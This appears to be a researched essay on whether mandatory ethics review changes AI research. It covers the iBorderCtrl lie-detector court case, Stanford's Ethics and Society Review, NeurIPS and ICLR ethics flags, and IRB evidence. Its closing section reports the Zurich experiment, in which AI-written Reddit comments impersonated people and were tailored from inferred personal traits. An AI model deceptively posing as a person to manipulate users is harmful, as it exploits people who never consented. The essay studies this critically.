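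In the largest project of this kind, doctoral students visited about twenty laboratories in several countries. Fisher and his colleagues reported changes in how some researchers ran experiments and handled safety. These reports are closer to evidence of change than anything in the EU's records, because they link particular conversations to particular decisions. But the students who tried to influence the researchers also judged whether they had succeeded. The laboratories had agreed to take part, and the researchers might have made some of the changes anyway.

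The method could suit AI because many important choices look too small and technical for an ethics report. An engineer on the emergency-ranking project needs a measure of how ill past patients were, and might use hospital admission because that column in the data is complete. An ethicist working alongside the engineer could ask which patients tend to be sent home when they should have been admitted. If nobody asks, the model may learn to repeat those mistakes, and the project's documents will probably mention the choice only in a brief note on data preparation.

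*Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) proposes that ethicists join medical AI development teams and discuss issues with them regularly as they arise. This has much in common with the ethics by design that the Commission recommends, but it gives someone the job of doing it. It remains mostly a proposal about good practice. To measure its effect, a funder could randomly assign ethicists to half of a group of similar AI projects, then have independent engineers test all the resulting systems for the same faults.

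### Timing, access, money and freedom to speak

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but some patterns are plausible. One is that early advice is easier to follow. The ethics panel that changed the coeliac study in 2005 objected before the scientists had recruited any children. In the maritime project MARISA, the EU reviewers raised the use of social media data about two-thirds of the way through, when changing the design would probably have meant discarding finished work.

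But early advice isn't enough if the team can ignore it. The coeliac panel also had leverage, because the lead scientist needed its agreement to get the money. Neither an advisor nor an ethics team can withhold a grant. An advisor comes closest by asking the funder to check the project, which is a drastic step against the people who pay the advisor's fee. Advisors may therefore have the most influence when the consortium believes they would take that step.

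Ethicists inside the team generally have the best access. They can see unfinished work and hear about problems that no one would put in a report to the Commission. But they also share the project's interest in success. MARISA relied partly on one of its own members when it judged its use of Twitter data safe. That judgment may have been correct, but it would have been more convincing coming from an independent advisor. The Commission suggests adding an independent board to an inside team, which addresses both access and independence but costs more.

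That price is not extreme. A €6 million project that spent the same 3% to 5% on ethics as the Human Brain Project would have €180,000 to €300,000, enough to employ an ethicist for two years or more at typical academic salaries. Few projects will spend that much voluntarily, and the money would be wasted on a project with no serious ethics issues. The spending makes most sense for the minority of projects that reviewers send to a full assessment.

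The Human Brain Project shows that money does not guarantee influence. Its ethicists had a large budget, seats in its governance and ten years, but it is still unclear which experiments they changed. They could publish, however, so outsiders can see which risks they noticed and debate whether the project responded adequately. An ordinary advisor's advice is usually secret. It goes to the consortium and sometimes to the funder, and anyone else has to request it or, as with iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded lie detector for travellers, go to court.

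## Access to ethics reports and the case of the iBorderCtrl lie detector

The court case over iBorderCtrl gives outsiders a rare view of what ethicists wrote inside an EU-funded AI project. Much of that view comes from judges who read confidential reports and outlined them. The project received €4.5 million from Horizon 2020 and was due to run for three years from September 2016. The EU's Research Executive Agency managed the grant.

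### How the detector was meant to work

The iBorderCtrl consortium wanted to speed up border control by sorting travellers before they arrived. According to the Cyprus Mail, a computer-animated border guard would question travellers over a webcam, and software would check their "micro-gestures", which are small, brief facial movements, for signs of lying. At the border, people with a low risk score would pass through and the others would face further checks.

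The lie detector was only one component of the system. Patrick Breyer, the civil liberties activist and former member of the European Parliament who brought the case, also lists tools for checking documents, matching faces and finding hidden people on his page *iBorderCtrl*. In an essay for about:intel, he adds that the system would search police databases and travellers' Twitter accounts to calculate the risk score. A wrong result from the detector would therefore lead to extra checks, not an automatic refusal, though a border guard might find it hard to ignore a result suggesting that a traveller had lied.

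The detector's developers trained neural networks on examples instead of writing rules such as "liars blink more", and Breyer writes that even they don't know which signs the software uses. An ethics reviewer therefore could not have judged the detector by reading its rules, and would have needed its error rates on people who were not in its training data.

### What the tests could show

Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University, a consortium member, developed the detector. James O'Shea, Keeley Crockett and colleagues described an early test in a 2018 conference paper, *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*. About 30 volunteers packed a suitcase and answered the animated guard's questions, some truthfully and some deceptively. About three-quarters of the software's judgments were correct.

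If each volunteer counts as one trial, luck alone would produce a result that good less than one time in a hundred. But with only 30 people tested, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from below 60% to almost 90%. The volunteers were also acting out a scenario and had little to lose. Real travellers may be tired or frightened even when they are honest.

Even a true accuracy of 75% would be poor for border screening. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 lies about something important. Out of 100,000 travellers, the detector would flag 75 of the 100 liars, along with 24,975 honest people. More than 99% of the people sent for further checks would have told the truth.

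Research on lying gives little reason to expect much better. *Cues to Deception*, Bella DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 review of earlier experiments, examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had no detectable link to it, or only a weak one. Charles Bond and DePaulo later found that people who judge whether others are lying are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Software might detect patterns that people miss, but the patterns have to exist and hold for people it was not trained on. Ella Jakubowska of the digital rights group EDRi told the Cyprus Mail that expressions vary with culture and with some disabilities. If so, the software would make more errors for some groups than for others.

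The project also ran pilots in Greece, Latvia and Hungary, which could have tested this. According to Patrick Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner had to admit, after two parliamentary questions, that the project had not evaluated the detector's error rate, the share of people it classified as potential liars, or whether it made more errors with some groups. The admission presumably concerns the pilots, since the Manchester team had published an accuracy figure for its own test. Breyer was summarizing the answers, and he had earlier said that a March 2020 reply left his questions unanswered.

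The agency and Breyer even disagree about who took part in the pilots. The agency argued in court that only border guards and project staff could take part, and Breyer submitted web pages to contradict this. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the judgment in his case, accepts the web pages as evidence but does not resolve the disagreement.

In 2019 the Commission defended the science, saying that independent experts had assessed the proposal and that a technical review had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, "including the statistical significance of the automatic deception detection system". Statistical significance is weak support, because it only means that the detector probably does better than chance. According to Breyer, the agency also told the court that a project's methods need not be scientifically recognised to receive EU funding.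 That policy is reasonable, since research exists partly to test doubtful ideas, but it makes the missing error rates harder to excuse, because they were the most useful thing the pilots could have found out.

### What the ethics reports are known to contain

The ethics experts who reviewed the proposal let it go ahead, but their reasons are not public. Breyer notes that the EU published nothing about the reviewers or the results of such reviews. *EU*, an article on research ethics by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, argues that the fact that reviewers approved an automated lie detector at all casts doubt on the review procedure.

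The approval of iBorderCtrl is, on its own, weak evidence that ethics review failed. A panel could sensibly have allowed tests on consenting volunteers if the tests measured how often the detector was wrong and about whom. An outsider would most like to know whether the reviewers set that condition. Today the project would probably meet the criteria for a full ethics assessment because it involved automated profiling of behaviour.

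More is known about the project's own documents, because the judges read them. Three are relevant here:

- The ethics advisor's first report describes how the developers should take ethical and legal concerns into account, both during the research and in any later use. It includes recommendations.
- A report on profiling and stigma covers the risks to individuals and groups. It analyses the problem of false positives (honest people whom the software marks as liars) and false negatives, and gives a first list of the project's risks and safeguards.
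- A legal and ethical review, written by one of the universities in the consortium, explains how the project's technologies were to comply with EU and national law.

The project noticed the main risks. At the hearing in February 2021, the presiding judge said the documents dealt with matters such as people's ethnic characteristics, according to a press release from Breyer's office in Statewatch's *EU* (2021). The consortium also acknowledged on its website that technologies like iBorderCtrl's might threaten fundamental rights and needed more research before anyone used them.

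It is unclear whether the EU's reviewers deserve any of the credit. The General Court treated the legal and ethical evaluations, and the independent advisor's assessment of them, as compulsory steps in the project, but its judgment does not make clear whether the reviewers had asked for these steps or the applicants had offered them.

There is much less evidence that anything changed. The advisor made recommendations, but the progress reports most likely to show how the team responded remain secret. The one visible clue is discouraging, because the project's ethicists analysed false positives on paper but, if Breyer's account of the commissioner's answers is right, nobody measured how often they occurred in the pilots.

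Breyer was worried about harm to future travellers, and did not claim in court that the project had violated the rights of anyone in the pilots. In 2021 he thought the detector was unlikely to be used at EU borders again, but feared that it could spread to insurance claims or job applications. The Manchester researchers had patented the technology and were selling it through a company, Silent Talker. If European border guards never adopt it, bad publicity and weak science could explain that just as well as the ethics work could. The EU did not give up on the idea at once. It also put €8 million into TRESSPASS, which Breyer calls a follow-up project and which studied, among other things, how to assess a traveller's sincerity.

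### Breyer's request and the 2021 judgment

In November 2018, Breyer asked for the documents on the project's approval and those the project had produced since. He relied on the EU's 2001 regulation on public access to documents, which lets institutions refuse a document if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. In January 2019 the agency released parts of three documents and withheld eleven others, including all the ethics reports, and Breyer sued that March.

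On 15 December 2021, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled part of the agency's decision but left the agency to work out exactly which passages to release. The codes below are the project's own document numbers.

| Document | What the agency wrongly withheld | What it may withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of the project | It never ruled on this part of the request and had to do so | Not decided |
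| D1.1, advisor's first report; D1.2, profiling and stigma; D2.3, legal and ethical review | Border policy, the legal background, and general ethical questions about automated lie detection and risk assessment | The evaluation of iBorderCtrl's own tools and methods, and the measures planned for them |
| D1.3, appointment of the ethics advisor | The document, apart from personal data | Personal data, which Breyer had agreed to leave out |
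| D2.1, requirements | Border procedures in the countries concerned and the general state of the technology | The system's design and the project's own methods |
| D2.2, system architecture | General passages repeated from D2.1 and D2.3 | The technical design |
| D3.1, data collection devices | Descriptions of products already on the market | The consortium's recommendations on which to use |
| D7.3 and D7.8, communication plans | Plans to promote the project to anyone other than possible business partners | The strategy towards business partners |
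| D8.1, quality management | Nothing | Everything |
| D8.3, D8.4, D8.5 and D8.7, progress and annual reports | Nothing | Everything |

This division is nearly the reverse of what someone evaluating the ethics review would need. A summary of privacy law is easy to find elsewhere, but the public can't easily get the advisor's view of this detector or learn how the team responded.

The judges reached this result by treating the specific ethical analysis as know-how. The reports explained how the project would deal with each concern, which revealed its techniques and strategy. In the EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), a summary of the arguments for the hearing, Breyer replies that a technology's ethical risks are not in themselves a trade secret. The court partly agreed, holding that anyone could infer from the project's published aims that such a system raises ethical concerns, so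 the agency could not keep the existence of those concerns secret to protect the consortium's reputation.

Breyer also argued that a university has no commercial interests to protect. The court rejected this argument, and the Manchester team did have such an interest, because its researchers were selling the detector through their company. That interest also weakens the evidence for the detector, since, according to Breyer, the only published scientific assessments of it came from the same university.

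EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* welcomed the court's recognition that the public has an interest in debating whether surveillance technologies are desirable and deserve public money. In the same paragraph of the judgment, however, the court held that people could have that debate using the results that EU projects must publish anyway. It therefore found no overriding public interest in releasing the rest.

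That reasoning is weakest for the ethics review. A project publishes results about the technology it tested, but it does not have to publish what its ethics advisor recommended or which recommendations it ignored. The published results also cannot include an error rate if the project never measured one.

### The appeal

Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. He no longer disputed that the remaining material was commercially sensitive, and argued only that the public interest outweighed this. The court dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, as the European Commission's *Application in 2023 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2024) records. The judges accepted that publicly funded research can create a public interest in access, but found public funding too general a reason to override the consortium's interests.

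The appeal judgment nevertheless corrected the General Court on two points of law, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt. The General Court had suggested that the public interest was partly protected because EU institutions and member states could ask to see a project's results. The Court of Justice answered that such access serves different people and purposes, and that the information stays confidential afterwards.

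The Court of Justice's other correction matters more for ethics review. The General Court had pointed out that the rules require EU-funded projects to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that this duty doesn't create a presumption that a project has complied, so it can't justify withholding documents that people need to check whether it has. The same reasoning applies to the ethics appraisal as a whole, since a contract that requires the highest ethical standards doesn't show that the project met them.

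Neither error helped Breyer, because both concerned additional arguments that the lower court's conclusion did not depend on. He obtained many documents after the first judgment, though with considerable redactions. By his account, the parts still withheld include the specific ethical concerns about iBorderCtrl, the analysis of false positives and the safeguards against stigma.

### The case for confidentiality

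The agency had serious reasons for secrecy. A consortium may include companies that hope to sell what they develop, and Horizon 2020 rules let them own their results. The agency argued that competitors could copy the consortium's methods or exploit its weak points when bidding for contracts, and that investors might lose interest. It also feared that researchers would stop applying for grants if their confidential reports could become public. The General Court did not share that last fear, because the access rules already require officials to weigh legitimate interests before releasing anything.

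Confidentiality could also improve the ethics work. An advisor may write more frankly if only the project and the funder will read the report, and engineers may admit to faults that they would hide from a journalist. Even when these reports were kept from the public, the EU agency received them and could act on them.

Some of the agency's other arguments were weaker. It told the court that competitors could learn from the progress reports which steps had proved unnecessary, saving them time and money. That is a fair objection to releasing a company's design secrets, but if one publicly funded team finds that a safeguard fails, the public would benefit if the next team knew. According to Breyer's press release, the agency's lawyer also said at the hearing that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary", a claim that goes well beyond protecting trade secrets.

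The redactions also covered material that had little to do with technology. During the case, Breyer removed the black bars from one of the communication plans and published it on his website. The General Court criticised him for not waiting for its ruling, though this did not affect his right to sue. According to Breyer, the hidden passages showed that the consortium knew the detector could not be used at borders without new legislation, and planned to approach lawmakers and border authorities to encourage such legislation.

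Breyer calls this lobbying with research money. A more charitable reading is that EU projects must publicise their work, and telling lawmakers about a legal obstacle is part of that duty. The passages matter on either reading because the Commission was publicly describing iBorderCtrl as research that did not envisage deploying a working system. An ethics reviewer who relied on that description might have concentrated on the volunteers and given less thought to future travellers.

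The grant agreement also limited confidentiality to four years after the planned three-year project, so that period ended on 31 August 2023, a week before the appeal judgment. Its end did not automatically make the documents public, because commercial interests can outlast a contract. But the General Court had noted that anyone may file a new request and that the agency must then consider whether circumstances have changed.

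### AlgorithmWatch's requests

iBorderCtrl was not an isolated case. AlgorithmWatch spent 18 months requesting documents about EU-funded border projects. The agency often answered late or only in part, and asked it to limit its requests to ten documents per project. When the organisation asked about several projects separately, the agency sometimes treated the requests as one, which in its case reduced the limit to three documents per project.

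The agency released the grant agreement for NESTOR, another border project, but with 170 pages redacted. Such heavy redaction can hide the project's binding ethics commitments, because the applicants' ethics self-assessment becomes part of the agreement. But the agreement also contains budgets, staffing and technical plans, so the number of redacted pages alone doesn't show that the agency hid anything about ethics.

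For two other projects, MELCHIOR and ODYSSEUS, AlgorithmWatch found almost none of the reports that were supposed to be public by then. Some project websites had gone offline or been replaced by unrelated sites. Since secrecy can't explain these gaps, they suggest that publication sometimes fails because nobody enforces it. This also weakens the General Court's assurance that published results would be enough for public debate.

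Access to EU documents is sometimes better than this. The European Commission reports that in 2023 it released 35.7% of requested documents in full and 48.3% in part. Most of the exceptions it applied protected personal data, and about 9% protected commercial interests. These figures cover the Commission's own departments and all subjects, so they don't show how the agency treats requests about AI research, where trade secrets are presumably a more common objection.

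### How secrecy affects the evidence

Under the rules that the courts upheld, two very different ethics reviews of iBorderCtrl could leave the same public record. In one hypothetical review, the ethics advisor asks for error rates by ethnic group, the results are bad, and the team stops using the lie detector in its risk score. In the other, the advisor asks for a clearer consent form and the team provides it. In both cases, the public could see an advisor's report with the relevant pages blacked out, which would not help a reader judge whether the advice had changed the project.

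The agency's refusal to release an ethics report is weak evidence that the report is embarrassing. An agency with good examples of ethics advice does have a reason to publish them, and the presiding judge asked whether it would not be in the agency's own interest to show that it had nothing to hide. But the agency seems to have refused documents without much regard to what they contained. It withheld D1.3 as commercially sensitive on the grounds that the document evaluated the project's technology, when it consisted of the advisor's CV and a letter accepting the job.

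Secrecy also affects which cases become known. Journalists and activists ask about projects that already look alarming, so the public hears about lie detectors and border drones. If an advisor persuaded a hospital project to fix a biased model, nobody outside would know to request the report. The public cases may make the EU's ethics procedure look worse than it is, and the Commission can't easily correct that impression while the relevant documents stay confidential.

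AlgorithmWatch recommends publishing the applicants' answers to the AI questions and the reviewers' documents, along with each project's risks and countermeasures. The companies would object to parts of that, sometimes with good reason. But much of the conflict arises because the reports mix ethical judgments with technical detail. An advisor could put the system's design in a confidential annex and write a public page that lists each risk, the recommendation and whether the team followed it. For iBorderCtrl, that page might have listed a recommendation to measure how often the detector accuses honest travellers, marked as not done.

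## What has been measured in other mandatory reviews

Most EU ethics reports stay confidential, so the better evidence on whether mandatory review changes AI research comes from other reviews. Stanford University has surveyed and interviewed researchers whose projects it reviewed. Large machine learning conferences publish many papers together with their reviews, so outsiders can compare reviewers' objections with what the authors did about them. Ordinary research ethics committees are much older than either, but there is little evidence on how well they protect people.

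### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Since 2020, applicants for AI grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before the institute releases any money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the review's first year in *ESR*. They created it to fill a gap in US research ethics rules, under which committees review risks to human subjects but should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

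Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world in the first part. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their design applies them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely.

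The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on scientific merit and sends only those to the ethics panel. At least two academics read each proposal, usually one from a related field and one from a more distant one. They score their level of concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must respond. Those teams correspond with the panel's chairs, and sometimes meet them, until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

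The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. Much more is known about what happened between submission and approval in Stanford's review than in the EU's, though the two would look equally weak if judged by refusals alone.

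One large project planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would displace teachers, whose data would train them, and whether software rewarded for keeping students enrolled would stop helping those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and work with experts on educational equity.

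The panel settled for less from a project on sensing stress at work. The panel asked what design features would stop an employer or a repressive government from using the sensors for surveillance. The team explained how it would protect its own data but not what might happen after someone commercialised the technology. The team then promised to explain the design's privacy features in every paper it published, and the panel accepted. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but they would do little to restrain an employer who bought the sensors.

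Bernstein and colleagues counted the risks that applicants raised in the 35 seed proposals and the ones that the panel added:

| Risk | Proposals where the applicants raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal representation in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Consent, data security and other matters for an ordinary ethics committee | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
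| Dual use, here meaning use by malicious actors | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel raised at least one new risk on 26 of the 35 proposals, including 18 that it passed without asking for a reply. It offered solutions less often, suggesting specific ways to reduce a risk on six proposals and a possible collaborator on two. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hard part, deciding how much a particular concern mattered.

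Ten of 35 Stanford applicants for AI funding raised malicious use themselves. In the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, applicants declared potential misuse in roughly one proposal in 300. Much of that gap must come from the subject matter, since the EU schemes cover every field. But the forms probably matter too, because Stanford applicants have to write about their project's risks to society, whereas EU applicants can tick "no".

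### What the 58% means

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, including 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All 23 were willing to go through the review again.

About 13 people reported an influence, but the sample is small enough that the 12 who didn't reply could change the result. The true share would be under 40% if none of them had noticed an influence and about 70% if all of them had.

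Researchers are the best source on whether writing the statement made them think of something new and whether the work felt worthwhile, because only they know. The survey is therefore good evidence that a funder can impose such a review without widespread opposition. However, 37% of those who had not been sent back said they would take part again only if they had to.

Self-reports are much less reliable on whether the research became safer. "Influenced the design" could mean a new research question or an extra paragraph. The respondents had just received money from the institute that required the review, and might want more. Some had applied partly because of the review, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured the respondents' attitudes beforehand. In addition, 73% thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which is a reason to like it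 that has little to do with safety.

The interviews are more informative because the interviewers asked what had changed. Four of the 16 researchers named a concrete change. For example, an engineering team studying well-being in buildings was considering making privacy its leading research question, and another project changed how it worked with local experts. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said that the panel's comments concerned data collection, which the team had already finished.

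The estimate of a quarter of interviewees is more cautious than 58%, but it still relies on volunteers describing their own work. Learning more would require comparing the original proposals with the systems the teams eventually built. Stanford planned to examine projects every year as part of their grant reports, which could show whether teams kept their promises.

### Later results and imitators

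By November 2024, the review had covered over 160 proposals involving more than 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to a letter from Stanford HAI scholars to the US National Science Foundation (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The letter does not include figures on how many projects changed or how many teams kept their commitments.

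The organisers have also rewritten the form to include common risks and questions, as early applicants had requested. This seems to have helped at least one team, which planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The team realised from the examples on the form that someone could use the software to find poisons, and proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel for help, and the organisers began work on a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

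The EU's applicants and experts seldom flag this kind of risk, and these applicants noticed it because the form gave them examples. It is less clear how much safer the software became, because the letter describes consultation and a framework but not what the team finally released or withheld.

The review has spread mostly within Stanford. A Stanford University overview (2023) reported that other schools and programmes there were exploring it, and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily reported that the board had also received requests to review projects outside the grant process. There seems to be no public example of another university that withholds AI grants in the same way. That may be because the arrangement needs a funder willing to delay its own grants and academics willing to read other people's proposals, and Stanford had both.

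### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried a lighter requirement on a much larger scale. Every submitted paper had to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it did not apply.

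The conference was unclear about whether ethical concerns could affect a paper's acceptance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that one official page promised that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, while another warned that papers could be rejected on ethical grounds. Technical reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

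In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, and the share was 25% among theory papers. The statements used more words for positive effects than for negative ones, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on their statement.

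Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Bias appeared in 24% and privacy in 19%, but effects on jobs in only 6%. The most common theme they counted was efficiency, at 30%, which is usually a benefit. Some authors discussed only benefits, and others copied the conference's suggested sentence that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society.

A few authors took the task very seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The mandatory statement thus let careful authors say more but had little effect on the others. It also came too late to shape most projects, because authors write up a paper after choosing the problem and running the experiments.

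In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors stated, among other things, whether they had discussed possible negative effects. The discussion was now optional and could appear anywhere in the paper. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found such discussions in 32.9% of the 2021 papers.

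The share of the conference's papers that discussed social effects fell from about 90% to about a third in the year after it stopped requiring them to. This is one of the clearest measured effects of any requirement covered here. Liu and colleagues may have missed discussions that used unusual wording, but they checked a dozen of the papers their search had passed over and found no such discussion in them.

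Few papers that discussed harms also took steps to reduce them. In a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements, 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm and 2.2%, or five papers, carried one out. Many authors left the problem to users of their method or to future researchers. The sample included only papers whose authors had chosen to write about negative effects, so the shares across all papers were probably lower.

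The current NeurIPS (2026) rules are similar. They require the checklist but not a separate section. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but not reject it, though the conference's chairs may refuse a paper on ethical grounds "in extreme cases".

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2021 NeurIPS also had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. The EU has apparently never tried this kind of duplicate review. The main purpose was to test how consistent acceptance decisions were, but the experiment also recorded ethics flags.

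*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three papers on both lists. Chance would have produced less than one match, so the reviewers were responding to something real. But each committee missed, or disagreed with, nearly nine in ten of the other's flags.

If all the flags were justified, each committee missed most of the problems the other found, and there were probably many more that neither found. But some flags were false alarms, such as those raised because a reviewer thought a paper's results were badly presented. Two ethics specialists then examined flagged papers. Both saw an ethical issue in about 39% of them, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed about the rest.

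Technical reviewers also clearly missed some papers that generated faces or voices, or that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The organisers found these papers late in the process by searching the submissions for certain keywords. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers had to run such a search again in 2022.

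The EU's ethics experts should do better than the NeurIPS reviewers, since they read proposals specifically for ethics issues, while a technical reviewer at NeurIPS has several papers to judge and an optional box for flagging ethics issues. But the experiment is a reason to doubt that the two experts who review most AI proposals in Horizon Europe will reliably notice a problem outside a standard category.

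### What authors did after a flag

When a conference accepts a paper on condition that its authors fix something, they usually do. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight main-track papers on ethical conditions, and all eight were eventually published. It rejected another because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. These cases show that a conference has leverage over authors whose papers are close to publication.

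But the conference rejects most papers for technical reasons, and their authors can submit them elsewhere. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tracked papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes rejected papers and their reviews. They identified 2,498 submissions from 2022 to 2026 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics. Among those rejected or withdrawn, they found 446 that later appeared in a new version, and compared the two versions of each.

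| What changed in relation to the ethics concern | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, the authors added safety tests, obtained consent, removed identifying information or restricted access to data. This is the most direct evidence in any of these reviews on whether an ethics objection altered the work, because anyone can check it by comparing documents, without relying on the authors' memories.

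Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview called peer review "really about an editorial process". Another described it as closer to a coin flip than a reason to change the research.

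The 17% may understate the flags' effect because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned over an ethics objection. Some of the other 83% may also have had nothing to fix, since many flags at NeurIPS turned out to be false alarms. The figure could also overstate the effect, because there is no comparison with unflagged papers. Authors often add tests between versions anyway, so some of the 76 might have made the same changes without the flag.

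Even specialist ethics reviewers mostly ask for more text. Liu and colleagues examined 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and found that two-thirds recommended adding material to the paper, while 6% recommended removing material. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and about a quarter asked for steps to reduce it. The EU's ethics requirements are likewise mostly for documents.

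### Do research ethics committees protect participants?

Ordinary research ethics committees have more power than was tested in these experiments. In the United States, where they are called institutional review boards, researchers generally cannot start collecting data from people until a board approves. One might expect decades of evidence that requiring approval protects participants.

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of 43 empirical studies of US ethics review boards. Much of that research described who sat on the boards, how long they took and how differently they treated the same study, but it didn't settle whether they protected participants. A broader review by Stuart Nicholls and colleagues in 2015 covered 198 papers and found no controlled trial of ethics review, randomised or not. Most of the research measured easily counted things, such as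 delays.

Official oversight has the same gap. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined this oversight in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The health department oversees about 2,300 US boards but inspects few of them. One of its agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, so inspecting every board once would take it more than 500 years.

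Inspectors also check whether a board follows the rules, but a board can follow them all and still miss a serious danger. GAO concluded that the two federal agencies responsible had not assessed how effective the boards are, according to *The Problem*, a University of Pennsylvania web page about this gap in the evidence. JD Supra reports that GAO recommended that the agencies "examine approaches for measuring IRB effectiveness in protecting human subjects".

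Boards may well prevent many abuses, even though this has not been proven, and the history of medical research before them is grim. As with EU ethics review, their effect is hard to measure because there is no similar unreviewed group to compare.

One way around this is to plant a known risk and see whether reviewers notice it. GAO did so in 2009, when its investigators sent three private boards a plan to test an invented surgical gel on patients. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often such reviews fail, but this method can show whether reviewers catch a known risk, which inspecting paperwork can't. A funder could use it for AI by slipping a few invented proposals with serious but hard-to-spot flaws into an ordinary round of reviews.

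### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers used accounts that posed as ordinary users, including some that claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In April 2025 the forum's moderators told users that they had been the subjects of an experiment.

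The researchers wanted to know how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts to tailor the reply. In one instruction, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

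An ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

The advice was not binding. Swiss law requires approval from an official ethics committee for research on disease and the human body, but not for a study of online persuasion. The university said that its committee's assessments were recommendations and that the researchers were responsible for the project.

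The researchers went ahead without telling users, which broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, that a person had checked every comment before it was posted, and that society needed to know how easily AI could manipulate people. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

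The harm had already occurred when the moderators learned of the experiment, because the researchers contacted them only at the end. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university said that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

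The committee had identified the problems that later caused the scandal, but it had no power to hold up the project until the researchers dealt with them. Under the EU procedure, a full assessment panel could have turned the same three pieces of advice into contractual requirements if the screening experts had referred the study to it.

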